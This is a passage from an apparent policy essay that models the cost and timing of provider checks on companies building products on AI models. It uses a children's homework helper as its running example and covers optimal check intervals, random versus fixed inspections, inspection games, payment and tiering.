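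Most of the available figures on the cost of complying with the EU AI Act come from people who want lighter rules. ACT | The App Association's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) says that European Commission estimates cited in the debate put compliance for one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. An opinion piece, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, cites a study by the German AI Association that puts yearly operating costs at €300,000, certification at over €200,000 and staff at €100,000. The piece doesn't explain whether the €300,000 includes the other two amounts. Even if these figures are right, they cover compliance with the whole law, and re-verifying a product after its filter has changed should cost much less.

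### How often is a check worth its price?

A simple model can turn these costs into a schedule. Suppose a provider checks a product every T years. Material changes happen λ times a year on average, each check costs c, and an unnoticed material change does h dollars' worth of harm for every year it lasts. The checks then cost c/T a year. A change can fall anywhere between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, and λ such changes a year do harm worth hλT/2. Together,

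yearly cost = c/T + hλT/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T* = √(2c/(λh)).

In an illustrative case with two material changes a year, $5,000 per check and $100,000 of harm for each year a change goes undetected, checking about every 82 days minimizes the total cost. The checks cost roughly $22,360 a year and the remaining harm costs the same, for a total of about $44,700. Srivastava's suggested maximum of 90 days for the most serious risks is close to this interval only by coincidence, since the inputs are invented.

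If an automated check costs $5, the best interval is about 2.6 days and the total falls to about $1,400 a year. The interval scales with the square root of the price, so a check that is a thousand times cheaper shortens the interval only about 32-fold. OpenAI already scans plugins more often than this, every day. The statistical test by Chauvin and colleagues costs less than $5 to run, about a thirtieth of the price of earlier text-only tests, so most of the $5 would pay for somebody to investigate the occasional alert.

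The price c should include the integrator's costs as well as the provider's. If the homework company's preparation costs were as large, relative to the reviewer's fee, as the Department of Defense expects for its contractors, a $5,000 review would cost about $16,300 in total. The formula then gives 147 days between checks. A provider that counted only its own costs would check more often than is best for the two companies combined.

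Rough estimates of the inputs are good enough, because the yearly cost changes slowly near its minimum. Checking twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises that cost by only 25%, as does using an estimate of h that is wrong by a factor of four.

Putting a price on harm is harder to accept when the harm is a thirteen-year-old reading instructions for self-harm. A provider can avoid naming a price by setting the longest average exposure it will tolerate. An average of one week, for instance, requires a check every two weeks, which costs about $130,000 a year at $5,000 per check. That limit still implies a price on harm, because the provider chose not to pay for weekly checks.

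A provider with 1,000 integrators would need nearly 4,500 reviews a year to check each one every 82 days, at a total cost of about $22 million. At the $260 an hour that the Department of Defense assumes for outside specialists, $5,000 pays for about 19 hours per review, so the work would occupy around 48 people full time. Skilled reviewers may be hard to find. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time for organisations that independently evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI. Reviewing a homework product is easier but draws on some of the same skills. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reports delays in designating the bodies that will assess high-risk products.

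### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that every check detects every material change. If each check has an independent 50% chance of detecting a change, the average exposure triples, from 41 days to 122. Some checks miss the same kind of change every time, so running them more often doesn't help. For example, hashing the helper's prompt won't alert a provider to the thirteen-year-olds, whether it's done every 2.6 days or once a year.

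It also assumes that changes are independent and that their harms add up. The homework helper's changes were worse in combination, since a moderate filter mattered much more after the schools joined. Changes may also come in bursts, such as before a school year, which makes a check soon afterwards more valuable than one in a quiet month.

Finally, λT has to be small. The simple formula treats every change as new harm, even if the product had already departed from its approved configuration. If changes arrive at random and harm depends only on whether the product has departed from that configuration, the exact share of time it spends in that state is

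1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

With checks every 82 days, the exact share is 19%, compared with 22% from the approximation. Using the exact share moves the best interval to 97 days but saves less than $500 a year. The approximation is much less accurate with yearly checks, giving 100% when the exact share is 57%.

The exact version also limits the value of a check. At two material changes a year, a product just restored to its approved configuration stays there for six months on average, so one check can prevent at most about half a year of harm, or $50,000. The table applies both versions to some of the prices reported by Switch Labs and MediaPost, again with λ = 2 and h = $100,000.

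| Price of one check | What it buys | Best interval, simple formula | Best interval, exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Automated check (illustrative) | 2.6 days | 2.6 days |
| $540 | Scan under Google's scheme | 27 days | 28 days |
| $5,000 | Review by a person (illustrative) | 82 days | 97 days |
| $15,000 | Google's scheme in 2019, low end | 141 days | 200 days |
| $75,000 | Google's scheme in 2019, high end | 316 days | Never worth the price |

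The table treats all five as perfect checks, which is generous. A $540 security scan of the homework helper, for example, would probably not check its prompt or its audience.

### Reviewing each change instead

A provider can also review changes as they happen. If the homework company edits its prompt every week and each review costs $500, it pays $26,000 a year. If software sorts the edits first and sends only 5% of them to a person, it pays $1,300 a year, plus a little for the software. Most open-source projects record prompt edits far less often than weekly.

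The reviews work best alongside scheduled checks. Suppose the reviews stop nine out of ten material changes before release. The scheduled checks then have to catch only one material change every five years, so the best interval between checks rises from 82 days to 258. The remaining harm and the scheduled checks cost about $14,100 a year. The reviews bring the total to about $15,400, roughly a third of the cost of using the schedule alone. This saving depends on the company reporting every change, including the contract with the schools.

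Reviewing changes before release lets harm continue when the change is a fix. Suppose somebody finds a way round the helper's filter that does harm at the same rate of $100,000 a year, and the company writes a fix the same day. A two-week wait for review allows about $3,850 of harm, and a six-week wait allows about $11,500. If the company installs the fix at once and the provider reviews it within two weeks, a fix that fails or opens an equally bad hole also allows about $3,850 of harm. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected harm is about $385, a tenth of the harm from a two-week wait.

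Developers tend to see their own changes as fixes, as the developer who lowered the helper's filter in April did. A provider could therefore limit immediate release to changes that restore the approved version or only add restrictions, and review them afterwards. The later review is necessary because even a new restriction can do harm, for example by making the helper refuse to give a distressed student a crisis line number.

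### Fixed dates or surprise checks

An integrator that knows the date of the next check can work hard just before it and relax just after, which *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) calls "window dressing". Random dates prevent this, but they are worse than fixed dates at finding accidental changes.

With fixed checks every T days, an accidental change goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average. If every day has the same chance of a check and the average gap is still T, this doubles to T, because a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. For example, gaps of 20 and 144 days average 82, but a change has an 88% chance of falling in the longer one. It goes unnoticed for 64 days on average, compared with 41 for two equal gaps and 82 for fully random dates.

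In the simple model, the best random schedule has a check every 58 days on average and costs about $63,200 a year, which is $18,500 (41%) more than the best fixed schedule. The extra spending removes the predictable gaps between checks. With fixed dates, an integrator could run a weak filter for 80 days out of every 82 and pass every check. If checks instead came at random, once every 82 days on average, an integrator who ran a weak filter for any 30-day period would have about a 31% chance of being checked during it.

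Varas and colleagues compare inspections at fixed intervals with random ones. In their model, a firm's quality can change at any time and depends on effort that the regulator can't see, while the firm profits from a reputation for good quality. Fixed intervals are best if the regulator mainly wants to know the current quality, while random inspections, with the same chance at every moment, are best if it mainly wants to keep the firm making an effort. Their examples are restaurant hygiene inspections, which are random, and aircraft checks, which happen every 400 to 600 flight hours.

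When both aims matter, the best policy gives each firm a "holiday" after an inspection, because another inspection so soon would reveal little. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms and moves the rest to a list from which it picks at random. A provider could use this policy by keeping two lists of integrators. The holiday suits honest companies, but a dishonest one could use it to weaken its filter, so it should be short where evasion is the main worry.

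Checking on one random day in each 82-day period is a compromise that raises the mean exposure only from 41 days to 48. But an integrator checked on the fifth day knows that it won't be checked again for the next 77 days.

### Integrators that count the visits

Game theorists have studied this last problem since the Cold War. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a classic game by Dresher, in which an inspector has to spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods. The inspected party counts the inspections and breaks the rules in at most one period. The paper mentions arms control as an application.

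The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose a violation is worth 1 to the integrator if it goes undetected and −1 if the provider catches it, while obeying the rules is worth 0. If the provider always inspects in the first period, the integrator waits and violates the rules undetected in the second, for a payoff of 1. Let q be the probability that the provider inspects in the first period.

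- If the integrator cheats at once, it can expect (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.
- If it waits, it can cheat safely when the provider has already used its inspection, and otherwise has to behave. It can expect q.

The provider does best by making these equal, which gives q = 1/3. The integrator's expected gain then falls from 1 to 1/3 with no additional inspections. The provider should save its inspection for the second period two times out of three, because an integrator that has already been inspected knows it won't be inspected again.

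Cheaper checks also deter evasion. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the simplest inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to inspect while the other player decides whether to comply. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, both players choose partly at random, so some violations and some inspections always remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* considers a game with a limited number of inspections.

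Suppose a weak filter earns an integrator $10,000 if nobody checks and costs it $40,000 if somebody does. Cheating and complying are then equally attractive when the chance of a check is 20%. If a check costs the provider $5,000 and prevents $50,000 of harm when it finds a violation, the provider is indifferent between checking and not checking when 10% of integrators cheat. In equilibrium, the chance of a check is therefore 20%, and 10% of integrators cheat. Raising the integrator's loss to $90,000 halves the chance of a check to 10%, but 10% of integrators still cheat, because that share depends only on the cost of a check and the harm it prevents. Cutting the cost of a check to $5 lowers the share who cheat to 0.01%.

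A provider can do even better if integrators believe its promises. In this example, a binding commitment to check 21% of the time would make cheating unprofitable for everyone. Once integrators started to behave, the provider would be tempted to save money by skipping checks, so it might have to publish how many it carries out.

Providers may be able to skip some reviews of integrators that report their own changes. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an inspector who wants a firm both to comply and to admit when it doesn't. In the model's best arrangement, the inspector checks the firm at regular intervals but suspends inspections while the firm reports that it is out of compliance. An inspection would then reveal little that the firm hadn't already admitted. If the homework company reported in April that its filter was on moderate, the provider could use its next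 review on another integrator and discuss the filter with the company directly.

The timing of a check matters only when the check is too expensive to run continuously. A provider that hashes the prompt in every request does not need to keep its check dates secret, because it checks every request.

### Who should pay

Charging the integrator is appealing because the integrator makes most of the changes and profits from the product. It also gives the company a reason to bundle its edits and keep good records. But a flat fee is hardest on small companies. Under the illustrative schedule, checks alone cost about $22,360 per integrator. That adds about 2% to the bill of a company that spends $1 million a year on a model, but a company that spends $10,000 would pay more than twice as much for checks as for the model.

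The reviewer's independence is another worry. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may end up "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list other possible sources of money, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and large customers in regulated fields. Insurers have their own reason to want accurate results because they pay for the harm. There is little evidence on how well any of these would work for AI, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one.

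If the provider pays, it has a strong incentive to automate the check, but most of the harm falls on users. A provider that bore a tenth of the $100,000 would gain at most $5,000 from preventing half a year of harm, which is what the check costs. It would therefore have no financial reason to check, even though the check would be well worth its cost to providers and users combined. Liability for harm, or a duty to check, would bring the provider's incentive closer to the overall benefit.

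The provider could sensibly pay for automated checks of every integrator and recover the cost through its ordinary prices, which a few dollars per check would barely affect. Integrators could pay for reviews that their own changes require, up to a limit based on how much they spend on the model. The provider should pay for reviews triggered by its changes to the model, because otherwise the homework company would have to pay for a change it didn't make.

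### Sparing small integrators

The model gives a reason to treat integrators differently. Suppose a small product could do only $1,000 of harm a year. With two material changes a year, a check that costs more than $500 is not worth doing, which rules out the $5,000 review. A $5 automated check about every 26 days would keep the combined cost of checks and harm to around $140 a year. For a product that could do $1 million of harm a year, the same interval is right for the $5,000 review.

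Existing schemes use tiers. Internal auditors typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate ones every 12 to 24 months and low-risk ones every 24 to 36 months, according to Gomez and colleagues. Google sets an app's tier by the sensitivity of its data, its number of users and other signs of risk. It lets unverified apps reach up to 100 new users, so developers can try out an idea before paying for anything. This cap applies over a project's lifetime and can't be reset. Google's *Security Assessment* says that certificates an app already holds can reduce the number of checks. An app's tier can rise at its yearly renewal, and an app that reaches the top tier stays there.

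According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act included simpler conformity assessments for small mid-sized companies, on the grounds that disproportionate costs could keep them out of the market. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn that start-ups unable to afford even a basic audit might not launch their products.

A company's size is an imperfect guide to danger, though. The US Small Business Administration's advocacy office asked the Department of Defense to reduce the number of small contracts that need the middle level of certification. The department refused to adopt such a presumption and bases its requirements on the information a contractor handles. A weapons design stolen from a firm of ten people does as much damage as one stolen from a large firm. The advocacy office also asked for guidance on enclaves, which are separate parts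 of a business that can hold the sensitive information and be assessed alone. An integrator could similarly keep a children's version of its product separate from the adult one, so that only the children's version needs the more expensive review.

For AI products, the tier should therefore depend on who the users are, how many there are, and what the product can do, and it has to change when any of these change. If a provider recalculated tiers only at a yearly renewal, as Google may do, the homework helper could serve schools for seven months at the rate for a small adult product. A better rule would move the product to the higher tier on the day the school contract began, and the company could include the cost of the review in the price it quotes the schools.
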